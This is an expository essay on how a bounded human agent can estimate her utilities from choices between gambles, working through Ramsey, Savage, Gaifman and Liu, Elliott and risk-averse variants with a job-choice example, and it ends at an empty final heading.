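# How an agent that cannot consider every possibility can estimate its utilities from choices between gambles

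## Expected utility and the limits of a real agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and values bear on its choices. In this literature, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The standard account of how a rational agent should choose is expected utility theory. Under this theory, an agent that cannot be sure how its options will turn out should prefer the option that is best on average, with each outcome weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is.

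To apply expected utility theory, an agent needs probabilities, which measure how likely things are, and utilities, which measure how much it values them. Decision theorists usually derive both from the agent's preferences, but the proofs that this works assume preferences over an enormous range of options, most of which no one will ever face. A real person has compared only a few options, has little time for arithmetic, and overlooks some possibilities. She therefore also has to work out how far to trust the numbers she reaches this way.

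### States, acts and consequences

In the usual model of a decision, a state is one way things could be, described as fully as the decision requires. The agent has no control over which state is the actual one. A consequence is what the agent ends up with, including everything about the result that matters to her. An act is an option, which the model treats as a rule that assigns a consequence to each state.

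The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates the scheme with a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelette. The two possible states are that the egg is fresh and that it is rotten. Cracking it gives a large omelette if it is fresh and a ruined omelette if it is rotten. Leaving it out gives a small omelette either way. Both acts are gambles, since a gamble here is any act that assigns consequences to possible states, even if the consequence is the same in every state. A gamble can have infinitely many possible consequences, but the gambles used to measure utilities need only a few, often two. "The egg is fresh" is a hypothesis, a claim about which state obtains.

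The cook has only her own degree of confidence about freshness, because no one has given her fixed chances like those of a roulette wheel. Decision theorists call this degree of confidence her subjective probability, or credence. It runs from 0 to 1, and her probabilities for all the states must add up to 1.

Utility is a number that represents how much the agent values a consequence. The word once meant pleasure, and that older meaning still misleads people. In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers whatever motivates the agent, including duty, habit and concern for others, so a mother who knowingly takes on hardship for her children may be choosing the option with the highest utility for her.

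With these pieces in place, the expected utility of an act $f$ over states $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is

$$EU(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i)\, u(f(s_i))$$

where $P(s_i)$ is the agent's probability for a state and $u(f(s_i))$ is the utility of what the act yields in that state. Suppose the cook is 0.9 confident that the egg is fresh, and that a large omelette has utility 1 for her, a ruined one 0 and a small one 0.7. Cracking the egg has expected utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Leaving it out has 0.7. She should crack it, and she should go on thinking so until her confidence in the egg drops below 0.7.

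The number of descriptions in such a model grows quickly. Someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend will value the lemonade more if the weather is hot. "I drink lemonade" is therefore too coarse to have one utility, and the modeller must split it into lemonade in hot weather and lemonade in cold weather. If it also matters whether a friend shares the drink, the modeller must split each of those again.

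### Why utility has no natural zero or unit

Ranking the consequences isn't enough to compare gambles by their averages, because different sets of numbers can fit the same ranking and change which gamble has the higher average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. An even gamble between consequences numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between consequences numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. But the consequence numbered 5 ranks highest, so numbering it 10 would preserve the ranking. The second gamble would then average 5 and look better than the first.

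Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, solved this by using gambles to measure utility. Suppose you would like a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. You can find out how close Bangkok comes to Cardiff by looking for the gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam that you find exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Finding utilities or probabilities by asking for preferences between gambles is called elicitation.

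The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If you had put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4, still three quarters of the way between them, and each new number would be four times the old one plus one. In general, an agent can replace every utility $u$ with $au + b$, for any positive $a$. Because the probabilities add up to 1, every expected utility then changes from $EU$ to $a \cdot EU + b$, so the ranking of acts stays the same. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers in the same way.

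Ratios of utility differences are the same on both scales. On each, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. "Bangkok is four times as good as Amsterdam" is true on only one scale, so it is not a fact about the traveller. The numbers also cannot be used to compare people, since two travellers with identical preferences may differ in how much the outcomes matter to them. An error of 0.1 in a utility means only a tenth of the distance between the two consequences that the agent arbitrarily labelled 0 and 1.

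### From preferences to numbers

The holiday example assumed that you value a gamble at its expected utility. A representation theorem removes the need for that assumption. It proves that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey certain axioms, then there are probabilities and utilities such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. One axiom, completeness, requires that the agent either prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. Another, transitivity, requires that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also rank A at least as high as C. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the probabilities are given and only the utilities are derived. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem uses more demanding axioms to derive both a single probability function and a utility function that is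 unique once its zero and unit are chosen.

The result means only that the agent behaves as if she were maximising expected utility; she need not have heard of the idea. Philosophers also disagree about what the derived numbers are. Constructivists hold that an agent's preferences define her utilities, so no other fact could bear on them. Their opponents think that utility is something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, and that preferences are one source of evidence about it, with introspection perhaps another. The dispute matters in practice for an agent with few preferences. Where she has no preference, constructivists can say that there may be no exact utility to estimate, while their opponents can say that there may well be one and that she could have it wrong.

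One family of arguments for obeying the axioms appeals to what can happen to agents who break such rules. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. The philosopher Hajek calls an agent's credences incoherent if such a set exists. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent gives a claim and its negation a probability of 0.51 each, pays 51 cents for a one-dollar bet on each, and so spends 102 cents to collect 100.

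### A standard for choices, or a procedure to carry out

Schwarz argues that expected utility theory is about which act a rational agent chooses, given her beliefs and desires, and not about the mental process that leads her there. On this view, some authors misread the theory when they take it to imply that she should survey all her options and their outcomes at each step and calculate. That would be absurd. Someone walking to the shop to buy soap could at any moment turn round, start running, check her shoelaces or hum the national anthem, and many of these acts would lead to different futures. Another encyclopedia entry, *Decision Theory*, likewise treats expected utility as a way of assessing what a decision procedure produces. *Duty and Doubt*, a paper on decision theory for moral views that include duties and prohibitions, also distinguishes a usable procedure from a criterion of what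 it is permissible to do given one's beliefs, and says that the aim is the criterion, except in special cases.

Schwarz adds that calculating expected utilities can itself fail to maximize expected utility. An agent at a fork in the road can turn left, turn right, or sit down, work out the expected utility of each turn and then take the better one. If turning left is worth 0.6, turning right is worth 0.5, and the time and effort of calculating take away 0.02, the agent who calculates first and then goes left gets 0.58, which is less than the 0.6 from going left immediately. A musician who tried to compute the expected utility of every possible next note would do even worse, because she would ruin the performance.

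The ideal agent of the theory can choose the best act without calculating, because it is already certain of everything its evidence entails, including which act is best. People can avoid calculating by forming a plan and sticking to it unless something surprising happens, by acting out of habit, as when they brush their teeth, or by doing what their peers do. Schwarz regards such habits and rules of thumb as potentially efficient ways of maximising expected utility, and thinks theorists are often wrong to present them as alternatives to it.

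This answers the objection that the theory demands endless arithmetic, but it is less help to the person at the fork if she has no habit to rely on. She can follow the advice "just take the better turn" only if she knows which turn is better, and as far as she can tell, she doesn't yet. Whether to calculate is then another decision under uncertainty. Some computer scientists build systems that treat it that way, with a separate step that sets the level of precision and puts in more effort when more is at stake. A bounded agent is one with limited time, computing power or awareness of possibilities. Expected utility matters to such an agent both as the standard for a good choice and as a procedure she may use with whatever probabilities and utilities she has managed to obtain.

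### What a bounded agent lacks

Hertwig and Kozyreva trace one line of criticism of the idealised agent to a 1955 paper by Herbert Simon, who objected that the classical model requires unlimited cognitive resources and a complete list of the relevant future states. His objection combines several limitations of real agents that need different solutions.

One limit is that a real agent has too few preferences. Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states. Even a problem with only ten states and five consequences has 5¹⁰ such acts, nearly ten million, which makes about 48 trillion pairs to compare. No one could consider them all, and the agent would have no preference between many of them. Schwarz asks whether you would rather lose your hearing or your ability to walk. You may have no clear preference even after long thought, but that need not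 mean you are indifferent. If you were exactly indifferent, adding £10 to one option should settle the matter, and for most people it wouldn't.

Many theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, therefore drop the requirement that preferences be complete. They require only that the gaps can be filled without violating the other axioms. There are usually many ways to fill them, each with its own probabilities and utilities, and the agent's actual preferences do not determine which one to use.

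Another agent may have plenty of preferences but not have worked out what her hypotheses imply. Schwarz gives the example of being offered £100 to find the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. The factors are 181 and 457. This follows from arithmetic you are already highly confident of, so by the rules of probability you should be confident of the answer too, but you are not. Chess is a larger example. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side has a winning strategy or both can force a draw, so with ideal players, one would resign or both would agree to a draw before the first move.

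Logical omniscience is the assumption that agents have no such gaps. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) proposes to model boundedly rational agents as people who are not logically omniscient. More willpower would not close these gaps. Fifty logically independent claims, which Schwarz calls an absurdly small number, combine into 2⁵⁰ possible worlds, more than a quadrillion. Without simplifying assumptions, an agent would have to store a probability and a utility for each world.

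Finally, an agent may never have thought of some hypotheses. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. They imagine a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers that the moth may or may not eat the cactus, but not that it might become a pest itself and eat the native plants. She has made no judgement about how likely that is. She may also be unaware of some options, such as a targeted chemical that might have served her better than either of the two she considered.

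There is no sharp boundary between an implication the agent has not worked out and a hypothesis she has not considered, and Steele and Stefánsson's broad definition of limited awareness includes even a momentary lapse. Still, the two problems have different remedies. Another question about her preferences can narrow a gap of the kind Schwarz describes, and more computing time may produce the factors of 82,717, but neither is sure to bring up the possibility that the moth eats the wrong plants.

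### Ana's decision

Ana can keep her present job, take a job in another city, or open a shop. She thinks the shop could either fail or thrive, and she measures all her utilities on a scale where a failed shop is 0 and a thriving one is 1. She need not regard these reference points as the worst and best things that could happen to her.

| Option | What Ana has to go on |
|---|---|
| Keep her post | Utility 0.6 |
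| Take the post in another city | Utility somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Open a shop | Probability 0.55 of thriving (utility 1), 0.45 of failing (utility 0) |

The 0.6 means that she is indifferent between her present post and an imagined gamble with a 0.6 chance of a thriving shop and a 0.4 chance of a failed one. Her estimate of how likely her own shop is to succeed is a separate number, the 0.55. The range for the new post could come from two similar comparisons. She prefers that post to a gamble with a 0.5 chance of the thriving shop, but prefers a gamble with a 0.8 chance to the post. Between those limits she has no view, and no reason to think one value more likely than another.

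The range reflects how few comparisons she has made. Her 0.55 might also change if she worked out what the rent, the takings of similar shops and the size of her savings together imply. And she has listed only two ways a shop could turn out.

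## Deriving utilities from a restricted set of gambles

### The standard gamble

Ana gave her present post a utility of 0.6, on a scale where a failed shop is 0 and a thriving one is 1. She got this number from a standard gamble, the von Neumann and Morgenstern procedure that also placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. The chances in such a gamble must be known, so Ana can picture drawing a ball from an urn of 100, where a red ball brings the thriving shop and any other ball brings the failed one. She varies the number of red balls until she would be equally happy with the draw or her post, and settles on 60.

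Each further consequence takes only one such indifference, even if its utility lies outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose Ana would prefer a chain of shops to a single thriving one. She looks for a gamble between a chain and a failed shop that she finds exactly as good as the single thriving shop. If the chance of a chain in that gamble is 0.8, then 0.8 × u(chain) = 1, and the chain has utility 1.25. Bankruptcy would be worse than a failed shop, so she looks for a gamble between bankruptcy and the thriving shop that she finds exactly as good as the failed one. If the chance of the thriving shop in that gamble is 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8 × u(bankruptcy) = 0, and bankruptcy has utility −0.25.

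The procedure requires Ana to value gambles in the right way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's main axiom for this is independence, under which an agent who ranks A at least as high as B must also rank a gamble between A and C at least as high as the same gamble with B in place of A. The procedure also requires Ana to know the chances in advance and to be able to imagine a shop thriving because of the colour of a ball.

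### Ramsey's method

Ramsey's method does not require an urn. As Gaifman and Liu (2018) recount in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, he began with the old practice of measuring someone's belief by the lowest odds at which she will bet. He thought this basically sound but saw two defects. An extra pound is worth less to a person the more she has, and some people like or dislike betting for its own sake. He therefore replaced money with outcomes on an abstract scale of value, and actual bets with preferences between gambles of the form "α if p, β if not".

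The method starts with a proposition p that works like the toss of a fair coin. It must be ethically neutral, which means that the agent values any two possible worlds equally if they differ only in whether p is true. She must also believe p to degree 1/2, which Ramsey can check without asking her for a number. He asks her to compare "α if p, β if not" with "β if p, α if not", where α and β are outcomes that she values differently. If she thought p more likely than its negation, she would prefer the gamble that gives the better outcome if p is true. If she is indifferent, her degree of belief is 1/2.

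With such a proposition, Ramsey can define what it is for two differences in value to be equal. Suppose the agent is indifferent between "α if p, δ if not" and "β if p, γ if not". Half of α plus half of δ then equals half of β plus half of γ, so

$$\alpha - \beta = \gamma - \delta.$$

Ana could use this to find outcomes halfway between others. Suppose she is indifferent between a job managing someone else's shop and a coin toss that gives her a thriving shop on heads and a failed one on tails. Here β and γ are both the manager's job, so the job is as far below the thriving shop as it is above the failed one, and its utility is 0.5. An outcome halfway between that job and the thriving shop would have utility 0.75, and her present post would fall between the two. If she could always find an outcome exactly halfway between the closest ones above and below her post, ten such steps would give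 the post's utility to within a thousandth.

The agent may not find an outcome with the value she needs for a comparison, so Ramsey's axioms guarantee a rich supply of outcomes. His first axiom is that there is an ethically neutral proposition believed to degree 1/2. Other axioms let him match values with the real numbers. Elliott (2017) points out in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* that one of these axioms rules out a best or worst outcome. For any outcome and any gap in value, there must be another outcome that is better by exactly that gap.

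Once the values have numbers, Ramsey can measure any other degree of belief. He looks for outcomes such that the agent is indifferent between α for certain and "β if p, γ if not". Her degree of belief in p is then

$$\frac{\alpha - \gamma}{\beta - \gamma}.$$

If Ana finds opening the shop as good as some sure outcome with utility 0.55, her degree of belief that it will thrive is (0.55 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.55. She is not neutral about whether it thrives, but the calculation still works because the outcomes β and γ already include whether the shop thrives or fails.

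The formula gives a single degree of belief only if it yields the same answer for all outcomes. Suppose a partner offers to share the shop's profits and losses. The shop's chances would not change, but it would be worth 0.9 to Ana if it thrived and 0.3 if it failed. With a degree of belief of 0.55, she should value this partnership at 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.63. But she might find it only as good as something worth 0.54, and the formula would then give (0.54 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.4. Ramsey excludes such cases with an axiom of consistency. Gaifman and Liu object that his only reason for adopting it is convenience. By elementary algebra, the axiom is equivalent to assuming that the agent values gambles at their expected utility on his scale, which is a large part of what the theorem was meant to establish.

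### What Savage's derivation demands

Savage derives probabilities before utilities, from preferences between acts, and uses seven postulates.

| Postulate | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| P1 | Her preferences between acts are complete and transitive. |
| P2 | States in which two acts have the same consequence make no difference to which act she prefers. |
| P3 | Her ranking of two consequences stays the same on the supposition that some event occurs, unless she treats that event as having no chance. |
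| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. |
| P5 | There are two consequences such that she would rather have one for certain than the other. |
| P6 | If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that changing the consequence of either act in any one of them would not reverse her preference. |
| P7 | If, given an event, she finds an act at least as good as each consequence another act could have there, she finds it at least as good as that other act. |

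An event is a set of states. To find out whether Ana thinks one event is more likely than another, Savage asks which one she would rather have a prize depend on. Her answers rank the events but don't give their probabilities. To get probabilities, he divides an event into two nearly equal parts and a small remainder, then keeps moving most of the remainder into the two parts. The remainder can become as small as he likes but never disappears, so to get two exactly equal halves, he has to join infinitely many pieces into one event.

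Savage therefore assumes that the events are closed under countable unions, which means that for any infinite list of events, "at least one of these occurs" is also an event. Gaifman and Liu note that he found this assumption peculiar. He did not want to require that probabilities add up over infinite lists, because he thought that an agent could be rational without a mathematician's training, but he saw no way to complete the proof without this assumption about events. It makes the set of events at least as large as the set of real numbers, and the agent must have preferences about acts that depend on any of them.

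Gaifman and Liu prove that the assumption is unnecessary. They divide events repeatedly, as Savage does, but keep track of all the remainders in a branching tree and shrink them together. They stop when the remainders are so small that, for every r, any r + 1 of the main parts are at least as likely as any r of them. Such partitions, with as many parts as one likes, determine a unique probability for every event, and the proof never joins infinitely many pieces.

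If the events need not be closed under countable unions, a countable collection of them, one that could be written out in an endless list, can be enough, with a small loss of precision. In Savage's system, every event contains a part with exactly a third of its probability, or any other fraction. Without closure under countable unions, there may only be parts that come as close to a third as one likes. Gaifman and Liu construct a model in which no event has a probability of exactly 1/2, so Ramsey's method would have no event to start from.

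P6 ensures that the collection is infinite, and even a countably infinite collection is far more than a bounded agent can consider. When there are only finitely many events, an agent's preferences usually constrain her probabilities and utilities but do not determine them uniquely.

### Constant acts

To derive utilities, Savage also needs to assume that every consequence has a constant act, which is an act that has that consequence in every state. He never lists this assumption as a postulate. It lets him rank the consequences by ranking their constant acts.

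Gaifman and Liu illustrate the problem with a traveller who can go to a nearby city by plane or train. She chooses the plane, but at the airport she finds that her flight has been cancelled. If the flight had run as usual, the consequence would have been something like "arrived by plane at four o'clock". The constant act for that consequence must produce it in every state, including the one in which the flight is cancelled. This is impossible, because no one can arrive on a flight that never left. Yet Savage's agent must rank this act among her real options.

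Savage's own examples have the same problem. In his omelette case, the source of the encyclopedia's version, there must be an act that makes a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one. In another example, a woman going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and does not know whether there will be somewhere to swim. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, explain that owning the racket cannot serve as the consequence because its value would depend on where the picnic is, and Savage needs consequences that are worth the same in every state. He therefore describes consequences more fully, as a refreshing swim with friends, for example, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while her friends swim. But the more a consequence includes, the fewer states it can occur in. The constant act for the swim would have to give her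 the pleasures of swimming even while she sits on the beach with her racket.

One could replace each consequence with a sum of money that the agent values equally, since she can receive money in any state. Gaifman and Liu reply that this gives up the main attraction of Savage's system, its ability to evaluate consequences other than winning or losing money and goods. Ramsey and Jeffrey avoid constant acts because they attach values to worlds or propositions and have no separate list of consequences.

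### Utilities from two constant acts

Gaifman and Liu's solution keeps Savage's framework but restricts it to gambles with finitely many possible consequences. They assume only two constant acts, one of which the agent prefers. In the traveller's case, these could be staying at home and having a friend drive her to the city, both of which are possible whether or not the flight runs. We assign their consequences, $a_0$ and $a_1$, utilities 0 and 1.

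These two consequences are enough to derive the probabilities, since we can always ask the agent which event she would rather have the better consequence depend on. Let $\mu$ be the resulting probability function. We then derive the utilities from the following comparison.

Take any other consequence $a$ that some act produces in an event $A$ with a probability above zero. For the traveller, $a$ is arriving by plane and $A$ is the event that the flight runs. Now consider the act that yields $a$ if $A$ occurs and $a_0$ otherwise: she arrives by plane if the flight runs and stays at home if it does not. No one has to arrive on a cancelled flight. Compare this with acts that yield the better reference consequence $a_1$ in some event $B$ and $a_0$ otherwise, and let $B$ become more and more likely. The number $\rho$ is the highest probability of $B$ at which she still finds the plane act at least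 as good. (Strictly, it is the least upper bound of those probabilities, since there may be no highest one.) Then

$$u(a) = \frac{\rho}{\mu(A)}.$$

The division is needed because the plane act yields $a$ only part of the time. Staying at home adds nothing, so the act's expected utility is $\mu(A) \times u(a)$, and $\rho$ equals this. Suppose the flight has a 0.5 probability of running, and the traveller is indifferent when her friend's lift has a probability of 0.3. Then $\rho = 0.3$, and arriving by plane has utility 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

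In their 2018 paper, Gaifman and Liu choose $B$ from within $A$, which works as long as $a$ is no better than $a_1$. For a better consequence, the comparison would wrongly give a utility of 1, because $\mu(B)$ cannot exceed $\mu(A)$, so $B$ must be chosen from all events, as in their 2015 paper. If the agent prefers even a half chance of $a$ to $a_1$ for certain, she can replace $A$ with a less likely part of it. Gaifman and Liu leave consequences worse than $a_0$ to the reader. One way to handle these is to find an event $B$ outside $A$ such that getting $a$ in $A$, $a_1$ in $B$ and $a_0$ otherwise is exactly as good as getting $a_0$ for certain. The utility of $a$ is then $-\mu(B)/\mu(A)$.

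The papers also differ about what has a utility. Gaifman and Liu (2015) assign a utility to a consequence together with the event in which it occurs, so arriving by plane could have a lower utility in a storm. The 2018 formula gives each consequence a single utility, which is safe only if the description of the consequence covers everything the agent cares about, such as whether there is a storm.

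Savage would have objected to giving up acts with infinitely many consequences. He granted that such acts might seem to have no practical use, since rounding the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond leaves a finite list of possible lengths. But he thought the same argument would show that infinite sets are irrelevant to all applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu answer that his system is meant to be a philosophical foundation for probability, and for that it only needs to cover choices between finitely many options with finitely many consequences. This seems right for estimating a real agent's utilities, since such an agent never has to compare anything else.

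Gaifman and Liu's more realistic agent need not treat impossible fantasies as real options, but she is still highly idealised. She has complete preferences over infinitely many gambles, including any that can be made by combining part of one act with part of another, and she has unlimited powers of deduction and computation. Savage noted that such a person would know the answer to every decidable question in mathematics, and Gaifman and Liu deliberately keep that assumption. Their repair would therefore help the traveller, but not someone whose difficulty is computational, such as being unable to find the factors of 82,717.

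Cassese's *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) requires even fewer acts. The set must include two constant acts and certain combinations of them with the other acts, but it need not include every act with finitely many consequences. Cassese gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the agent to value acts at their expected utility, apart from an extra term that can arise when the utilities have no upper or lower limit. Because he takes the utilities of the consequences as given, we can use his result to check whether an agent's valuations of acts fit her utilities, but not to derive those utilities.

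### A theorem for agents who make mistakes

Elliott relaxes the assumption of unlimited deduction. Like Ramsey, he uses gambles with only two outcomes, "$o_1$ if P, $o_2$ if not", but he also requires the agent to believe that $o_1$ implies P and that $o_2$ implies not-P. This allows "a thriving shop if the shop thrives, a failed shop if it does not", but not a gamble that gives her a plane journey if the flight is cancelled. The restriction excludes many of the incompatible pairings of outcome and condition that make constant acts so strange.

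Elliott finds the utilities as Ramsey did, by comparing differences with the help of propositions believed to degree 1/2. He then defines the agent's credence in P as

$$Cr(P) = \frac{U(o_1 \text{ if } P, o_2 \text{ if not}) - U(o_2)}{U(o_1) - U(o_2)}$$

for outcomes where $o_1$ is better than $o_2$. His axioms guarantee that this credence is unique and that her credences in P and in its negation add up to 1. They do not guarantee that her credences obey the other rules of probability. In one of his examples, the agent has a credence of 0.75 in P but only 0.25 in "P or Q", which P implies. An ideal reasoner could not have these credences, but someone who missed the implication might. The axioms require her to treat two propositions alike only if she believes that they are equivalent.

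Elliott regards three of his axioms as the least plausible, and shows what happens without each. One is a version of Ramsey's consistency axiom, which requires every gamble on the same proposition to give the same credence. Without it, he replaces the single credence with the smallest interval that contains all the credences these gambles give. Ana's shop gave 0.55 and the partnership gave 0.4, so if these were her only gambles on its success, the interval would be from 0.4 to 0.55. Elliott treats the interval as a limit on what her credence is likely to be, assuming that she comes close to valuing gambles at their expected utility. He does not take her credence itself to be an interval.

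Another of these axioms gives every gamble an exact utility by requiring that it be as good as some outcome or some even-chance gamble. Without this axiom, a gamble may have no exact utility and only lie between its nearest neighbours in her ranking. This could happen because her credence is imprecise, or because there are too few outcomes nearby to compare it with. Finally, Elliott drops completeness. If the gaps in her preferences can be filled in a way that satisfies the remaining axioms, each outcome gets the set of utilities it could have under the different ways of filling them.

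The theorem still requires a lot of a bounded agent. For every pair of outcomes, there must be versions as good as the originals that she can attach to the two sides of an even-chance proposition, such as that a coin will land heads, when she does not care how it lands. Elliott also has to specify beforehand which propositions she has any credence in, because her preferences can show how confident she is that the shop will thrive, but not which possibilities she has in mind.

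### Can be represented, or really has

All these theorems show that an agent can be represented as having certain utilities. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that it does not follow that she has them. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless bank teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences. A representation theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although these would now be wrong.

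The numbers are unique only given a particular rule for combining them, so their uniqueness does not help. Elliott credits the philosopher Lyle Zynda with an important discussion of this point in 2000. If we square each of Ana's probabilities, her confidence becomes 0.3025 in a thriving shop and 0.2025 in a failed one. If we also replace the expected utility rule with one that takes the square root of each confidence before averaging, every preference stays the same, but the two confidences no longer add up to 1. We cannot tell from her preferences alone which description is true of her.

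Meacham and Weisberg consider several ways of closing the gap. One could claim that people really satisfy the axioms and have the beliefs and utilities that the theorem assigns to them. But people systematically violate the axioms in experiments, and they also violate them in everyday life. For example, many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One could claim only that the theorem gives a good approximation, but Meacham and Weisberg think that rival theories of choice, no more complicated than this one, approximate people better. Or one could claim that people would have these utilities if their preferences satisfied the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that no one has evidence about such people, who might satisfy the axioms in many different ways.

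The remaining option is to define "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns, perhaps as an improved version of the ordinary idea of desire. Nobody can refute a definition, but this one implies that people who violate the axioms have no utilities. For those who satisfy them, the advice to maximise expected utility gives no guidance, since they do so by definition.

Meacham and Weisberg think that the same gap undermines the argument that people ought to maximise expected utility because they ought to obey the axioms. Suppose Jones wants above all to drink the glass of whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. If rationality requires only that he can be represented as maximising expected utility, he has done nothing irrational, provided that his behaviour fits the preferences of some possible person who objects to drinking.

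Elliott accepts that existing theorems do not support the inference, but he sees no argument that a better theorem could not. For the inference to work, he says, ordinary people would have to satisfy the theorem's axioms, at least for some limited class of gambles, and actually follow the assumed rule when they compare those gambles. The theorem would also have to assume very little about the form of their beliefs and utilities. Any idealised conditions, such as giving people time to think, must not change those beliefs and utilities much. He tries to meet these requirements, at least roughly, by using two-outcome gambles. He concedes that whether they succeed is an empirical question, but points out that even psychological models designed to fit people's violations usually combine some measure of belief with some measure of utility in a weighted average.

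The objection is strongest against those who want preferences to define utilities. Ana can instead treat her comparisons as evidence about how much she values her post, and check the resulting 0.6 against her feelings about the post and what she would say in other comparisons. This requires her to value these particular gambles at close to their expected utility, but not to satisfy Savage's postulates everywhere.

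### When the agent is cautious about risk

She may not do so even if she makes no slips in her answers. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, for example, a rational agent has an attitude to risk as well as probabilities and utilities. Under a rule of this kind, a cautious agent gives the better of two outcomes less weight than its probability. Suppose Ana weights the better outcome by the square of its probability and gives the worse outcome the remaining weight.

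Ramsey's test for a degree of belief of 1/2 still works. If Ana is indifferent to which side of the coin brings the better outcome, the two sides must be equally likely for her. But his definition of equal differences fails. On a coin toss, the better outcome now has a weight of 1/4 and the worse one 3/4. The manager's job that she finds as good as a toss between the thriving and the failed shop therefore has utility 0.25, and Ramsey's method would put it at 0.5. In general, take four outcomes in descending order of value, α, β, γ and δ. Her indifference between "α if heads, δ if tails" and "β if heads, γ if tails" now means that

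$$\tfrac{1}{4}(\alpha - \beta) = \tfrac{3}{4}(\gamma - \delta),$$

so the upper gap is three times the lower one. Ramsey's method would treat them as equal.

Elliott's theorem assumes that the agent is risk-neutral. If an agent is not, Elliott proposes using the preferences she would have if she were. This solves the problem in principle, as long as becoming risk-neutral would not change her utilities, but to apply it Ana would have to know how she would choose if she were less cautious.

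Ana can avoid this difficulty with a different set of questions. She picks two fairly bad outcomes, $x$ and the slightly better $y$, and considers only gambles in which heads brings something at least as good as either. She starts with the thriving shop and finds an outcome β such that "thriving shop if heads, $x$ if tails" is exactly as good as "β if heads, $y$ if tails". She then finds a γ such that "β if heads, $x$ if tails" is exactly as good as "γ if heads, $y$ if tails". In both comparisons, the drop in value on heads offsets the same improvement from $x$ to $y$ on tails. Since heads has the same weight each time, the two drops must be equal, whatever that weight is. If $x$ is worth 0.1 and $y$ 0.2, a weight of 1/4 puts β at 0.7 and γ at 0.4. Ana could also find out whether she is cautious by comparing these steps with the ones from Ramsey's method. This new method assumes that the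 weight of heads depends only on its probability and on the fact that it brings the better outcome.

The distortion does not affect some decisions. Ana found her post as good as a gamble with a 0.6 chance of a thriving shop and a 0.4 chance of a failed one. Opening her own shop gives her a 0.55 chance of a thriving shop and a 0.45 chance of a failed one. She should prefer her post, however cautious she is, as long as she prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.

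However, if the partnership's utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 also came from standard gambles, it appears to be worth 0.63, more than the 0.6 for her post. But if she squares probabilities, those gambles overstated all her utilities. Her post is really worth 0.36, and the partnership would be worth 0.81 if the shop thrived and 0.09 if it failed. With a weight of 0.55² ≈ 0.30 on thriving, the partnership is worth about 0.31 to her overall, so she would rather keep her post.

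## What a finite list of comparisons settles, and what to ask next

### Preferences as inequalities

Ana preferred the post in another city to a gamble with a 0.5 chance of a thriving shop, but preferred a gamble with a 0.8 chance to the post. Both gambles otherwise led to a failed shop. If $x$ is the utility of the post, these comparisons give the inequalities $x > 0.5$ and $x < 0.8$.

We can write any preference between gambles with known chances in this way. Suppose one gamble gives each consequence $c_i$ with chance $p_i$, and another gives it with chance $q_i$. An agent who values gambles at their expected utility prefers the first exactly when

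$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,u(c_i) > 0.$$

The chances are known numbers, so this inequality is linear in the unknown utilities. Indifference gives a linear equation. A utility function is admissible if it satisfies every inequality and equation on the agent's list, and a short list usually leaves many admissible functions. We can find out what the admissible functions have in common by using linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. If one option has higher expected utility than another under every admissible function, the list settles which is better, even if the agent has never compared them.

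Ana's list rules out the shop, since the shop's 0.55 is less than the 0.6 for her present post whatever the value of $x$. But the list doesn't settle whether keeping her post is better than moving, because moving could be worth anything from 0.1 less to 0.2 more than keeping it.

The conclusion about the shop depends on her probability being exactly 0.55. If she knew only that its chance of thriving was between 0.5 and 0.65, the shop might be better than her post. If she is unsure of both her probabilities and her utilities, calculating expected utility means multiplying unknowns together, so the inequalities are no longer linear and the uncertainties compound. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave an example of this compounding in 1931, which Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) recount in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*. The probability that a doctor will visit a patient is between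 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability that he will heal the patient if he comes is between 0.25 and 0.40. The probability that he does both could then be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.38.

### Answers that no utility function fits

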